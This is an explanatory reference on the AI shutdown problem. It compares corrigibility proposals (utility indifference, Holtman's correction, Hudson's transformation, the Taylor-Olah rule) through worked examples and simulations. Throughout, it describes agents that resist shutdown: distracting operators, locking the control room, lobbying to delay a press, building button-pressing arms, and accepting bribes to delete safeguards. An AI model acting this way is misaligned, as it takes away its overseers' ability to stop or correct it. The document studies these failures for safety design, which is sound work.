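# Can an agent prepare for its own shutdown without influencing it?

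## The shutdown problem and the signs that precede a shutdown

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that its operators can always turn off. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) divides it into three requirements: the agent shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, it does not try to prevent or cause the press, and it otherwise pursues its goals competently. An inert machine with an off switch meets the first two but does nothing useful. The problem is difficult for agents that plan ahead, because an agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it is still running, and a good enough planner will take that into account.

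The formal version of the shutdown problem goes back to Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, a workshop paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though rational agents have default incentives to resist one. They used shutdown, the crudest form of correction, as a small test case for corrigibility in general, and did not expect anyone to use their designs in a real machine. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, starts from the same concern, that an advanced AI will prevent people from turning it off because shutdown would interfere with its goals, and discusses the unorthodox idea of making being turned off the AI's primary goal.

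Shutdowns usually have precursors, which are events that make a shutdown more likely or signal it in advance. For example, an operator might frown at a screen, phone a colleague, or walk towards the button. An agent that notices a precursor can use the time to wind down, which means bringing its work to a state in which a halt does little damage. It can also use the time to stop the operator from shutting it down. The question is whether a designer can build an agent that winds down without interfering.

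### The three-step model

Soares and colleagues use a scenario with three steps. The agent takes a first action, a1. The programmers then either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent learns which from a single observation, o. Finally, the agent takes a second action, a2. The agent has a probability distribution over observations for each first action, p(o ; a1), so it can work out how each possible first action would affect the chance of a press. Most of the trouble arises because the probability of the observation depends on the first action.

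The agent maximizes expected utility. A utility function U(a1, o, a2) gives a score to each complete course of events, and the agent reasons backwards: for each a1 and o it finds the best second action, A2(a1, o), and then it picks the first action with the highest average score,

Σ over o of p(o ; a1) × U(a1, o, A2(a1, o)).

U combines two utility functions. The normal utility, U_N, scores outcomes when nobody presses the button. It is the programmers' first attempt to write down what they want, and they include the button because they do not trust it. The shutdown utility, U_S, scores outcomes after a press and rewards a safe halt. Soares and colleagues assume that the programmers already have a U_S, and concede that this is unrealistic. The equivalent function in *Utility indifference*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, favors halting current tasks with as little further impact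 as possible and then becoming inactive.

The designer's job is to combine U_N and U_S into a single U that meets five desiderata:

1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down after a press.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press its own button or otherwise bring a press about.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
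5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes U_N.

Soares and colleagues knew of no U that satisfied the whole list.

A programmer could write a separate routine to halt the machine instead of putting all this into the utility function, but the agent might then have a reason to remove the routine. This is a problem of reflective stability. A decision rule is reflectively stable if an agent using it would not choose to replace it. In Arbital's example, engineers add a shutdown function to an agent whose code still searches for ways to make paperclips. If the agent can edit its own code and correctly predicts that the shutdown function will reduce the number of paperclips it makes, it has a reason to delete the function. An agent whose utility function scores halting as the right outcome once the shutdown button is pressed has no such reason, and would write the routine itself if it were missing.

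### Reacting to the channel without influencing it

In this model the agent's first observation is the button, so it cannot see a press coming. This gap came up in a 2016 online discussion of a decision rule by Jessica Taylor and Chris Olah. A small example with a coin prompted one participant to propose a further goal, that the agent should update on and react to events that correlate with a certain channel without trying to influence that channel. For shutdown, the channel is the whole route from the humans' judgement through the button to the signal. The participant had in mind cases where humans visibly reach for the button several turns before pressing it, and cases where their decision depends on things the agent can also see, such as a lightning strike on the agent or a suspicious surplus of paperclips. The participant added that perhaps no agent can meet this goal robustly, in which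 case it would be good to find that out.

One reason to want an agent to prepare for shutdown is that an abrupt halt can do harm. *Corrigibility* raises the case of an agent that is halfway through constructing a building when it receives the shutdown signal. If it drops control of the heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it dismantles what it has started, parts of the agent must stay active for hours or days after the order to stop. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an online introduction to the paper, describes an AI that coordinates drones around the world and can either land them before it shuts down or let them fall out of the sky. Ten minutes' notice would make either problem much smaller if the agent used that time to prepare.

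The other reason is that programmers press the button mostly when they see U_N going wrong, so their alarm is evidence of a mistake in the agent's goal well before anyone touches the button. An agent that waits for the press will keep doing whatever caused the alarm until the operator reaches the button. The three-step model captures only part of this, since its agent has no doubts about U_N and cares about an approaching press only because of the penalty U_S assigns to a bad halt.

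"Influence" needs a definition, because almost everything an agent does changes the chance of a shutdown a little. Soares and colleagues mention an agent that takes extra trouble to make a new subagent corrigible. The programmers notice, feel reassured, and become less likely to press the shutdown button, but the agent has not manipulated them. Influence here means choosing an action *because* it changes the probability of shutdown, in either direction. An unchanged overall probability doesn't show that the agent has left the decision to people. A commenter under the post *What's hard about the shutdown problem* considers an AI that presses the button in many situations where people do not want it pressed, and blocks it in equally many where they do. People lose the choice the button was meant to give them, even though the overall probability of shutdown is the same.

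There are several places along the channel where an agent could intervene:

- The press. The agent jams the button or disables the code behind it.
- The human decision. It deceives the operators about how the work is going, or talks them out of stopping it. It might also frighten them into stopping it.
- The precursor. It locks the door to the control room, so that nobody can start walking to the button.
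- Its own view of the precursor. It turns its camera away, or never spends anything on looking.

An ordinary expected-utility maximizer loses nothing by accepting free information, so the last item sounds perverse. But designers who want an agent to be neutral about the button usually have to change the ordinary rule, and the changed rule may leave the agent blind to a press. A commenter under *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a post comparing two such rules, described an agent that estimates the chance of a press by assuming a pattern of behavior different from its own. If that pattern would never provoke a press, the agent is confident that none will come and makes no effort to check whether one has.

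### Conditioning and intervention

Reacting to the channel and influencing it correspond to two different operations on probabilities. A standard example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation*, is a barometer. A drop in air pressure lowers the mercury in the barometer and soon afterwards brings a storm. Someone who sees that the mercury is low should expect a storm, because low mercury is evidence of low pressure. This is conditioning, which means revising probabilities on learning a fact, including the probabilities of that fact's causes.

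Now suppose that someone lowers the barometer's column by drawing off some of the mercury. The column is as low as before, but it no longer indicates rain. This is an intervention, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as do(x). An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and cuts it off from its causes, so the value is no evidence about them. The variable still has its usual effects.

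Some signs that precede a shutdown share a cause with it, while others help cause it. An operator's worried face is of the first kind, like falling mercury in a barometer before a storm. The operator's alarm causes both the worried face and the button press, so covering the camera that shows the face will not make the press any less likely. The operator's walk to the button is of the second kind, since it leads to the press, and an agent that blocks the corridor prevents the press as well. The two signs may be equally good warnings, and an agent that conditions on either one will expect a shutdown. But only the walk gives the agent a way to influence whether the shutdown happens, and it is also the more obvious sign.

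### A running example

The following example is this reference's own, and its numbers are invented. An agent works in shifts. In each shift, an operator walks to the shutdown button with probability 0.1. If the operator walks to the button, it is pressed with probability 0.9. If not, somebody still presses it with probability 1/90, so the overall probability of a press is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1/90 = 0.1. The agent sees whether the operator is walking to the button (the sign) and then chooses one of three actions.

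| Action | Payoff without a press (U_N) | Payoff with a press (U_S) |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10 | −20 |
| Wind down | 6 | 0 |
| Distract the operator | 9 | −20 |

Continuing earns the agent the most, 10 points, if nobody presses the shutdown button, but a press in mid-task loses it 20. Winding down gives up 4 points of work so that a halt does no harm. Distracting the operator takes a little effort, so it earns 9 points if nobody presses, but it cuts the chance of a press after the sign from 0.9 to 0.1. The other two actions don't change that chance. This model adds only an observation before the first action to the three-step model. The payoffs already account for the last step, in which the agent halts as well as it can after a press.

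Conditioning and intervention can give very different probabilities. An observer who learns that the button was pressed should put the probability that the operator walked at 0.09/0.1 = 0.9. An observer who learns that it was not pressed should put it at 0.01/0.9, or 1/90. Under do(press) or do(no press), where the button's state is simply stipulated, the probability stays at 0.1.

The wanted policy is to continue without the sign, wind down with it, and never distract the operator. If p is the chance of a press, continuing is worth 10 − 30p and winding down is worth 6 − 6p, so winding down is better when p is above 1/6. The chance of a press is 1/90 without the sign, far below 1/6, and 0.9 after it, far above. The overall chance is 0.1, so an agent that used only the average would always continue, even while the operator was crossing the room. By the agent's own scoring, always continuing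 is worth 7 points a shift, always winding down 5.4, and the wanted policy 8.76, so the sign is useful even to an agent that never interferes.

### What an agent does if it simply switches between the two utilities

The most straightforward way to combine the functions, and the one that Soares and colleagues examine first, is a plain switch: U equals U_N if there is no press and U_S if there is one. After the sign, the three actions then have these expected utilities:

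- Continue: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−20) = −17
- Wind down: 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.6
- Distract: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−20) = 6.1

When the sign appears, the agent distracts the operator. Without the sign it continues, because continuing brings about 9.7 points and distraction could bring at most 9, even if it ruled out a press. Operators who would have stopped the agent in one shift out of ten now stop it in one out of fifty. The agent understands the warning, since it would wind down at the sign, as its designers want, if distraction were unavailable. The high chance of a press makes winding down better than continuing, but it also makes distraction better than either.

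The same reasoning applies beyond shutdown buttons, and *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* illustrates it with a casino. A gambler with an even chance of winning $100 or $10 expects $55. If the casino offers instead a three-quarters chance of $90 and otherwise $10, the gambler expects $70 and should accept, giving up $10 of the top prize for better odds of winning it. Likewise, an agent that scores the button being pressed higher than it not being pressed, or the reverse, will give up some of the higher score to make that outcome more likely, as long as its expected score rises.

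Soares and colleagues work out the price. Take a default action and a manipulative one, where the manipulative one is worse by an amount χ when nobody presses, but raises the chance of no press by δ. Let q be the chance of no press under the default, v the value of the manipulative action when no press comes, and c the value of the pressed case, the same for both actions. The agent then prefers manipulation whenever

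c < v − qχ/δ.

For the choice between distracting and continuing to work after the sign, v = 9, q = 0.1, χ = 1 and δ = 0.8, so the threshold is 8.875. The agent prefers distraction whenever a press is worth less than that, and in the example a press is worth −20.

Raising the value of the pressed case creates the opposite problem. Adding 30 points to every payoff in the right-hand column of the table doesn't change how the agent ranks ways to halt, since adding a constant to a utility function preserves its preferences. But a press after winding down now scores 30, three times the most that the agent can earn by working, so an agent with an easy way to alarm the operator would use it. Soares and colleagues prove the general result, which mirrors the first, and consider this direction potentially very dangerous because an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately do harm so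 that its programmers press it. Utility indifference starts from the idea of a correction that keeps the values of the two cases exactly equal.

The plain switch also gives the agent a motive to interfere with the sign. Suppose the agent could lock the control room before the shift begins, so that the operator never walks and the chance of a press is 1/90 throughout. Every shift would then be worth about 9.67 points, against 8.76 under the wanted policy, so an agent that could not distract the operator would sacrifice up to 0.9 of a point to lock the room. If the agent could distract the operator later, a shift without the lock would already be worth 9.31 points, so it would sacrifice up to 0.36.

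A designer who proposes something better than the plain switch has four questions to answer:

- Does the agent use the sign, continuing without it and winding down with it?
- Does it leave the press alone, including the human decision behind the press?
- Does it leave the sign alone, neither preventing nor provoking it nor looking away from it?
- Is its decision rule reflectively stable?

The plain switch does not stop the agent from influencing the press or the sign. The agent does use the sign, but for the wrong purpose once distraction is possible. The design is reflectively stable because the agent is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer with one fixed utility function, and it would gain nothing under that function by adopting another. Stability is harder to keep once designers alter the expected-utility rule. Arbital gives the example of an agent that must treat the chance of a press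 as a fixed number whatever it believes. Adding this exception to ordinary probability theory could break Bayesian updating, or the agreement between what the agent plans now and what it will choose later.

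## Paying the agent for being shut down: utility indifference

In the running example, a press in mid-task lowers the agent's score by 30 points, from 10 to −20, and that loss is its only reason to distract the operator. Designers can remove the reason by adding exactly the lost points back to the score when the press occurs. Stuart Armstrong devised this technique, called utility indifference, and *Corrigibility*, which he wrote with Soares and two others, adapts it to the three-step model.

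The agent has to recompute the payment from what it currently expects, because a fixed payment stops working when its prospects change. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts out exactly indifferent between working and halting, and then wins the lottery. Its prospects under U_N have improved, so the old payment no longer makes up for losing them, and the agent now wants to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed. If its prospects had worsened instead, it would want the button pressed so that it received the payment.

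### The correction term

The score without a press stays U_N. The score after a press becomes U_S + f(a1), where a1 is the agent's first action and

f(a1) = E[U_N | no press ; a1] − E[U_S | press ; a1].

The first term is the average normal utility over the cases in which the agent takes a1 and nobody presses the button. This bonus makes up for the lost work, so the agent has no reason to prevent a press. The second term subtracts the shutdown utility the agent expects after a press, so it has no reason to cause one.

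To see that the two cases balance, add f(a1) to the expected shutdown utility after a press. The two E[U_S | press ; a1] terms cancel and leave E[U_N | no press ; a1], which is also what the agent expects if no press comes. An average of two equal numbers is that same number, whatever their weights, so

E[U ; a1] = E[U_N | no press ; a1].

After a press, the agent can work out its best second action from U_S alone, because f adds the same amount to every second action and so can't change which one is best. This keeps the definition of f from being circular, even though f depends on how well the agent will do after a press, and the agent chooses its second action using U, which contains f. The same reasoning proves Theorem 3 in the paper, which says that after a press the agent acts just like an agent that maximizes U_S, and therefore shuts down.

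In the running example, each action has one payoff with a press and one without, so the correction is simply the difference between them.

| Action | No press | Press, before correction | Correction | Press, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10 | −20 | +30 | 10 |
| Wind down | 6 | 0 | +6 | 6 |
| Distract the operator | 9 | −20 | +29 | 9 |

With or without the sign, continuing is worth 10, distracting the operator 9 and winding down 6, so the agent continues. It leaves the operator alone because distraction would lose it 1 point and gain nothing. Winding down would lose it 4 points, also for no gain. On the designers' original scoring, an agent that continues after the sign averages −17, when it could have scored 0.6.

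Soares and colleagues prove this in general. The agent prefers whichever first action has the higher E[U_N | no press ; a1], and it would not accept any reduction in that quantity, however small, just to change the probability of a press (Theorem 4). It chooses its first action exactly as a U_N-maximizer would if it believed nobody would press the button (Theorem 5).

The agent in the example treats the sign the same way. It would give up nothing to lock the control room, since a shift is worth 10 with or without a walking operator. It would also give up nothing for a camera that shows the corridor, and it would switch the camera off if that saved a little electricity.

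### In what sense the agent disbelieves in shutdown

Theorem 5 is about what the agent chooses. The agent still uses ordinary probabilities, and if it reported them honestly after the sign, it would give a 0.9 chance of a press. With the correction, it ranks the first actions in the same order as an agent that received no compensation and assigned probability zero to a press. If the press came, that second agent could not update on it by ordinary conditioning, whereas the indifferent agent would see the press, switch to U_S and halt.

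The agent also "disbelieves" by conditioning, which means it supposes that no press came and revises everything else to fit. When it plans before the shift, it gives the operator's walk a weight of 1/90 instead of 0.1, because few shifts without a press include a walk. Once the operator is walking, the agent plans for the one case in ten in which the operator turns back.

If the sign were perfectly reliable, there would be no such case, and E[U_N | no press ; a1] would be undefined, like a division by zero. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, ran into this problem when he simulated the correction with an agent that could predict the press with certainty. He had the simulator use zero for the undefined quantity, and the agent went back to delaying the press. The cases from which the agent has to compute its compensation become rarer as the sign becomes more reliable.

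### Bad bets and machinery that will not stop

Suppose that, after the sign, someone offers the agent a bet on its own survival. It wins 1 point if nobody presses and loses 1,000 if somebody does. With a 0.9 chance of a press, the bet loses 899.9 points on average, but the indifferent agent accepts it. If somebody presses, the correction returns the 1,000 points and adds the 1 point the agent would have won, so the agent counts itself 1 point ahead either way. Continuing after the sign is a similar bet with smaller stakes. Compared with winding down, it gains 4 points with probability 0.1 and loses 20 with probability 0.9.

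Theorem 6 covers all such cases. Suppose one action is better than another by ε when nobody presses the shutdown button, and worse by δ when somebody does. The agent prefers that action no matter how small ε is or how large δ is.

Soares and colleagues apply this to a construction project. The agent writes the software that controls the heavy machinery, and with a little extra work it can make the machinery halt safely on a shutdown command. The extra work lowers U_N, so the agent doesn't do it, even if U_S heavily penalizes machinery that keeps running. The same goes for new subsystems and for changes to its own code. The agent therefore violates the fourth desideratum, that subagents and successors should obey shutdown commands too, and it won't prepare for a halt if doing so lowers U_N at all.

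They consider this failure harder to repair than the others because it follows from the balancing. An agent that acts *exactly* like a U_N-maximizer until the button is pressed can't use any resources to stay stoppable, so the fourth desideratum is in tension with the fifth. Preserving the shutdown behavior above all else would be no better, since the agent might use valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. By their account, Armstrong's version avoids the machinery failure, but its agent still acts as if it had false beliefs and so takes bad gambles.

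### Managing the news

An agent that won't spend resources to change the overall probability of a press may still spend them to change *which* events lead to a press. Soares and colleagues give the example of a coin toss. Under U_N the agent gets 10 utils (units of utility) if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The agent can just watch the toss, or first build a tiny arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

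If the agent just watches, the absence of a press is no evidence about the coin, and the expected utility given no press is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, and E[U_N | no press ; a1] is 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10, so the agent builds it. The coin is still as likely to land tails, and when it does, the agent shuts down. But the correction then gives the agent the average utility of the cases without a press, which are now all heads, so it scores 10 on tails too.

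The toss with the arm is worth 10 whatever the odds, so the agent would give up a certain 9 for it even if the coin landed heads only once in a million tosses. If the agent couldn't reach the button, it might again do harm to get it pressed, this time after every disappointment.

The agent also has the opposite incentive, to remove anything that causes a press after *good* news. Human operators may well press after good news, because they distrust U_N and an unusually high score under it may alarm them. In another invented case, half of all shifts bring a windfall worth 16 points under U_N, and the other half bring 4 points. The operators press the button after 90% of windfalls and 10% of ordinary shifts. Among the shifts without a press, one in ten had a windfall, so the agent values a shift at 0.1 × 16 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.2. If it could persuade the operators to press after 10% of windfalls and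 90% of ordinary shifts instead, a shift would be worth 0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × 4 = 14.8. Half of all shifts end in a press either way. The agent would give up almost 9.6 points a shift to reverse the operators' judgment about when to stop it, although it wouldn't give up any to make them press less often.

Soares and colleagues compare this with evidential decision theory, which the philosopher David Lewis criticized as an irrational policy of managing the news. They suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem, and Taylor and Olah's rule is an attempt at such a fix.

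### Computing the compensation at the moment of the press

Holtman keeps the idea of compensation but changes when the agent calculates it. He tests this on a simulated agent that runs a car factory for 25 steps. The agent earns 2 points for each petrol car it builds before people press the button and loses 2 for each one it builds afterwards. It always earns 1 for each electric car. People press the button at the end of step 6 unless the agent lobbies to move the press earlier or later. It can lobby in any step by building nine petrol cars instead of ten.

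Without a correction, the agent lobbied for a later press whenever it had any lobbying power, and with enough power it delayed it for the factory's whole life. Rewards chosen by hand had to be precise to prevent this. The lobbying stopped when an electric car built after the press earned exactly 2 points, but at 1.5 points the agent lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one.

The correction that Holtman settled on is

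f_c(x) = V_N(x) − V_S(x),

where x is the state of the world at the press, V_N(x) is what the agent could expect to earn from there under its normal rewards, and V_S(x) is what it can expect under its shutdown rewards. With this correction the agent built petrol cars for six steps and then, after the press, electric cars, at every level of lobbying power in the comparison.

Since x includes how the coin landed, the compensation after tails covers only what the agent could still have earned after tails. In the coin example that is nothing, so building the arm is worth 5, the same as watching. Holtman simulated a similar gamble with chances of winning from 0.3 to 0.7. The agent doubled its output for a step if it won, and built nothing and triggered the arm if it lost. With a correction modeled on the one in *Corrigibility*, the agent always gambled. With f_c it gambled only at even odds or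 better, as it would without an arm. It still built the arm in those cases because doing so didn't reduce its utility, which Holtman counts as a breach of the third desideratum. He proposes making the agent lose utility when it builds such devices.

The agent with f_c ignores warnings, like the earlier one. In one simulation it could interrupt production to install an improvement that would double its output of petrol cars. Although it knew exactly when the button would be pressed, it installed the improvement in step 6, the last step before the press, and never used it. Holtman accepts this as a drawback of making the agent corrigible. He also warns that it isn't quite accurate to say such an agent believes the button will never be pressed, because its calculations contain an exact prediction of the press, and that prediction affects its actions in some corner cases.

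In the discussion under his post *New paper* (2019), Holtman also pointed out that if the agent learns that people may be planning to press the button, it has no motive to investigate the values or emotions behind those plans, unless U_N supplies one. That knowledge would help it delay the press, but it doesn't care about delay. So the agent won't study people in order to manipulate them, but it also won't ask whether their alarm shows a mistake in its goal.

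### Attempts to make the agent care a little

Holtman tried two ways to make the agent prepare for what it would do after the button is pressed. In one simulation, a process was going to destroy the agent's ability to build electric cars at step 10. The agent with f_c would not give up even one car to prevent this, and it ended up producing nothing. Holtman then added a large penalty, g_c, for any state in which the agent could no longer earn some minimum under its shutdown rewards, and the agent gave up the one car. The penalty also applies in the imagined future from which the agent calculates its compensation, so it gives the agent no reason to try to influence whether the button is pressed.

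A penalty of this kind keeps shutdown possible, but it doesn't depend on how likely a press is. In the running example, a floor between −20 and 0 on the shutdown payoff would rule out continuing whether or not the operator is walking, so the agent would always wind down. With a floor at −20 or lower, it would always continue. No floor gives the wanted policy, because that policy requires the agent to act differently when it sees the operator walking.

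The other attempt was to give the agent only 90% of the correction, so that its earlier decisions would take some account of the time after the press. Holtman tested this on an agent that could build a second assembly line with its own controller. With the full correction, the agent was indifferent between a controller that would obey a stop signal and one that would not. With 90%, it built the one that would obey, but it also began to lobby a little for a later press.

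In the running example, after the sign, a 90% correction makes distracting the operator worth 8.71, continuing 7.3 and winding down 5.46. The agent starts to distract the operator as soon as the correction falls below about 96%, and it never prefers to wind down, whatever the correction. If distraction were impossible, it would wind down once the correction fell below about 81%. So in this example, any concern about the press strong enough to make the agent prepare is more than strong enough to make it interfere.

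### Successors, sabotage and bribes

Unlike the agent in *Corrigibility*, the agent with f_c has a reason to preserve its own shutdown rewards. Its correction subtracts what an agent with the *original* shutdown rewards would earn after the press. If it let someone alter those rewards, its successor would earn less than that amount, measured by the original rewards, and the agent would lose reward overall. Holtman proves this for any world that meets a few stated conditions, including that a press has some chance of happening.

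A large enough outside offer can defeat this protection. In one simulation, a stranger offered the agent extra petrol cars if it deleted the correction. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, and its successor then lobbied for the button to be pressed later. Adding a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function raised the number of cars needed to just over 5,000.

Holtman also found that the agent could inflate its compensation. V_S(x) estimates the reward an imagined agent would earn if it had only the shutdown rewards. If the real agent builds a device that detects such an agent and sabotages its production, the estimate falls and the compensation rises. In simulations, the agent built the device and then lobbied for the button to be pressed earlier, so that it would collect the compensation sooner. A revised correction calculates both terms for an agent that still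 physically carries the full reward function, so the device has nothing to detect.

Both versions ignore side effects on the button. The simulated agent disabled or pressed the button when doing so raised a step's car production by 1%. Strictly speaking, this isn't influence, because the agent acted to make more cars, but the operators still lost control of the button. Holtman's remedy is to build the button so that tampering with it always uses up resources.

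In the discussion of *New paper*, a commenter objected that an agent with no incentive to misbehave may still run a search process, such as its own machine learning, and has no incentive to make sure that the resulting successor shares its indifference. The commenter also doubted that a model trained on such a utility function would end up with it. Holtman agreed that training might lose some of the indifference, and preferred to add the correction to a finished agent. The commenter answered that a finished model might be too opaque for that, and that the model might act dangerously during training. Holtman conceded that successor agents still posed hard problems. In an example from his paper, the shutdown rewards count only complete cars, so they give the agent no reason to ensure that a subagent building petrol engines can be stopped. He expects that advanced agents will usually prefer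 subagents they can redirect, because the agents' own subgoals may change.

The commenter preferred a myopic agent, which cares only about its reward within the current episode (one run of its task). Holtman replied that an agent unable to consider long-term effects would often be unsafe, and that nobody knew how to make its successors equally myopic.

### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, uses a stricter myopia, in which the agent cares only about its immediate reward, and combines it with long-term planning by making that reward a *prediction* of long-term value. The transformation treats shutdown as a special case of changing an agent's goal, and it has three steps:

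1. Replace the agent's reward for an action by Q, the total future reward that the original goal would lead it to expect from that action, and have the agent ignore everything after the current step. It makes the same choices as before, including any that prevent a shutdown, because a shutdown lowers Q.
2. Let the agent refuse a shutdown at no cost. Each action now comes in two forms, one that refuses and one that accepts. An agent with a free refusal has no reason to spend anything on jamming buttons or deceiving people.
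3. Score both forms by the value of the refusing form, and add a small bonus δ for accepting. The reward is Q(s, a, refuse) + δ if the agent accepts and Q(s, a, refuse) if it doesn't, where s is the current state and a the action.

The agent therefore picks the action that would be best if it were going to refuse every shutdown, but then accepts shutdown. Hudson proves that the transformed goal doesn't reduce the agent's performance up to the first shutdown signal, assuming the rest of the world doesn't react to which goal the agent has.

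The coin-and-arm trick fails here. If the agent refuses the press after tails, the coin has still landed tails and the agent still gets zero, so the arm adds nothing to the 5 utils. The agent also can't gain by fooling itself about its prospects, because it can receive the reward between choosing an action and carrying it out. Hudson adds a penalty for creating successors that lack the same property, which requires a known list of the actions that would create them.

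Hudson tested the transformation on small grids, with agents that learned by trial and error. In the first experiment, the agent had to cross a tile that issued a shutdown 90% of the time, unless it first pressed a button that disabled the tile. With only the legitimate shutdown tile active, the transformed agent accepted a shutdown in 59 of 64 training runs, about as often as the tile issued one. An ordinary agent accepted in 5 runs, and an agent that could not refuse accepted in 1 and pressed the disabling button in 51. In the second experiment, the agent collected fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered a change of goal. The agent that could not refuse learned to avoid the supervised fruit, while the transformed agent picked it and accepted at least about 95% of the changes. Removing the ability to refuse thus led the agent to interfere earlier, with the events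 that trigger a correction.

Neither experiment gave the agent anything to gain by preparing for a shutdown. In the running example, the transformed agent would ignore the sign. The versions of the three actions in which the agent refuses the press are worth 10, 6 and 9, because a refused press does no damage. The agent therefore continues whether or not the operator is walking, and accepts the press in mid-task. Hudson suggests that designers can write the original goal so that shutdown is harmless, before they transform it.

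A designer might subtract 5 points whenever the agent continues or distracts the operator after the sign. Continuing is then worth 5, distracting 4 and winding down 6, so the agent follows the wanted policy. But the agent now scores lower when the sign appears, because a shift with a walking operator is worth 6 and any other shift is worth 10. The average shift is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6, so the agent would give up to 0.4 of a point to lock the control room beforehand. Hudson's definition of corrigibility allows this. It requires only that the agent's best actions be the same whether or not a legitimate signal can change its goal, and this agent would lock the room in either case.

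## Cutting the button off from its causes: the Taylor and Olah rule

The agent in *Corrigibility* would gain nothing from the button-pressing arm if it imagined the button's state as set from outside, because a state set that way is no evidence about how a coin landed. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor and Olah, 2016), posted online by 7 April 2016, sets out a decision rule based on interventions of this kind. Chris Olah had the idea, and Jessica Taylor helped to formalize it.

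The rule is meant for any goal of the form "maximize this quantity, but ignore any effect through that channel". Taylor and Olah's first example is an agent that tries to maximize a reward computed by a program. If the agent ignores its effect on the program's source code, it has no reason to rewrite the code to give itself more reward. In the shutdown problem, the channel to ignore is the button.

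### How the rule works

Let A be the agent's action, B the state of the button, C the outcome and U(C) its score. Let d be a probability distribution over actions, so that the agent may randomize. The agent compares d with an alternative d′ as follows:

1. Draw an action A from d, and let it lead to a button state B in the ordinary way.
2. Separately, draw an action A′ from d′.
3. Work out the outcome C of taking A′ in a world where an intervention sets the button to B.
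4. Average U(C) over all these draws.

In symbols,

v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], where A ~ d, B ~ P(B | do(A)), A′ ~ d′ and C ~ P(C | do(A′), do(B)).

The distribution d is optimal if no d′ scores higher than d itself on v_d.

A decision rule's press weight is the number it uses in place of the probability that the button is pressed. Under the Taylor and Olah rule, the press weight is the true overall probability of a press, given how the agent behaves. But the agent holds this weight fixed while it compares alternatives, so no alternative can score better by making a press more or less likely.

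The definition is circular, since the best behavior depends on the press weight and the press weight depends on the behavior. Taylor and Olah use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that a solution always exists. For each distribution d, take the set of distributions that score highest against it, called its best replies. Any mixture of two best replies to d is also a best reply to d. The sets also have a closed graph, which means that if a sequence of distributions approaches a limit, and their best replies approach a limit too, the second limit is a best reply to the first. The theorem therefore guarantees that some d is a best reply to itself. The same reasoning proves that games have Nash equilibria, and a program that finds Nash equilibria can find d, although the computation will usually be difficult.

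### Four actions and a coin toss

The theorem needs randomization, which Taylor and Olah show with a game where the agent has four actions. The agent's score is the number of paperclips if the button is not pressed. If the button is pressed, the agent scores higher by shutting down.

| Action | What happens to the button | Score with "not pressed" | Score with "pressed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | Nobody presses it | 0 | 10 |
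| Press the button, then shut down | The agent presses it | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | A human presses it | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | Nobody can press it | 9 | 0 |

No single action is optimal. If the agent shuts down at once, nobody presses the button, and with the button held at "not pressed", making 10 paperclips would have been better. If it makes 10 paperclips, a human presses the button, and with the button held at "pressed", shutting down would have been better. Pressing the button is worse than shutting down for the same reason, and destroying the button is worse than making 10 paperclips.

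With press weight p, shutting down scores 10p and making 10 paperclips scores 10(1 − p). Pressing the button scores 5p and destroying it scores 9(1 − p), so neither is ever best. The agent can only mix shutting down with making paperclips, and it will do that only if the two score the same, which requires p = 1/2. A human presses the button exactly when the agent makes paperclips, so the only solution is for the agent to make paperclips half the time and shut down the other half.

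The agent therefore never touches the button. But it expects to score 5 and really scores 0, because it shuts down when nobody has pressed the button and makes paperclips when somebody will press it. Destroying the button would have earned 9. A participant in the discussion of the rule gave an even simpler example, in which the agent outputs 0 or 1, an opponent sees the output and copies it, and the agent scores 1 only if the two numbers differ. The agent always scores 0, but under the rule it picks either number with equal probability and expects to score 0.5. In the comments on *Games for factoring out variables*, one participant concluded that rules of this type can do arbitrarily worse in real expected utility than an agent that takes its own influence into account.

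### Why a button-pressing arm gains nothing

In the earlier coin toss, conditioning on no press made the arm seem to raise the expected payoff from 5 to 10. Under do(no press), the coin is still equally likely to land heads or tails, so the expected payoff is 5 with or without the arm. Building the arm would therefore waste any resources it required.

Fixing the press weight without intervening would not be enough. Arbital describes an agent that uses a press weight of 25% but still conditions on the button's state. In its example, an asteroid has a 99% chance of striking Earth, and the agent commits to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid strikes. The agent then acts as if it had cut the chance of a strike to 25%.

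Making the press weight accurate doesn't help either if the agent still conditions on the button. Suppose the press weight starts at 10%. The agent commits to pressing if the asteroid strikes, because that seems to cut the chance of a strike to 10%. But this commitment makes a press 99% likely. Once the press weight is corrected to 99%, the agent prefers to press if the asteroid misses, because that seems to cut the chance of a strike to 1%. This makes a press only 1% likely, so the agent switches back, and it never settles on an action. If the agent instead sets the button by intervention, it calculates a 99% chance of a strike whatever it commits to.

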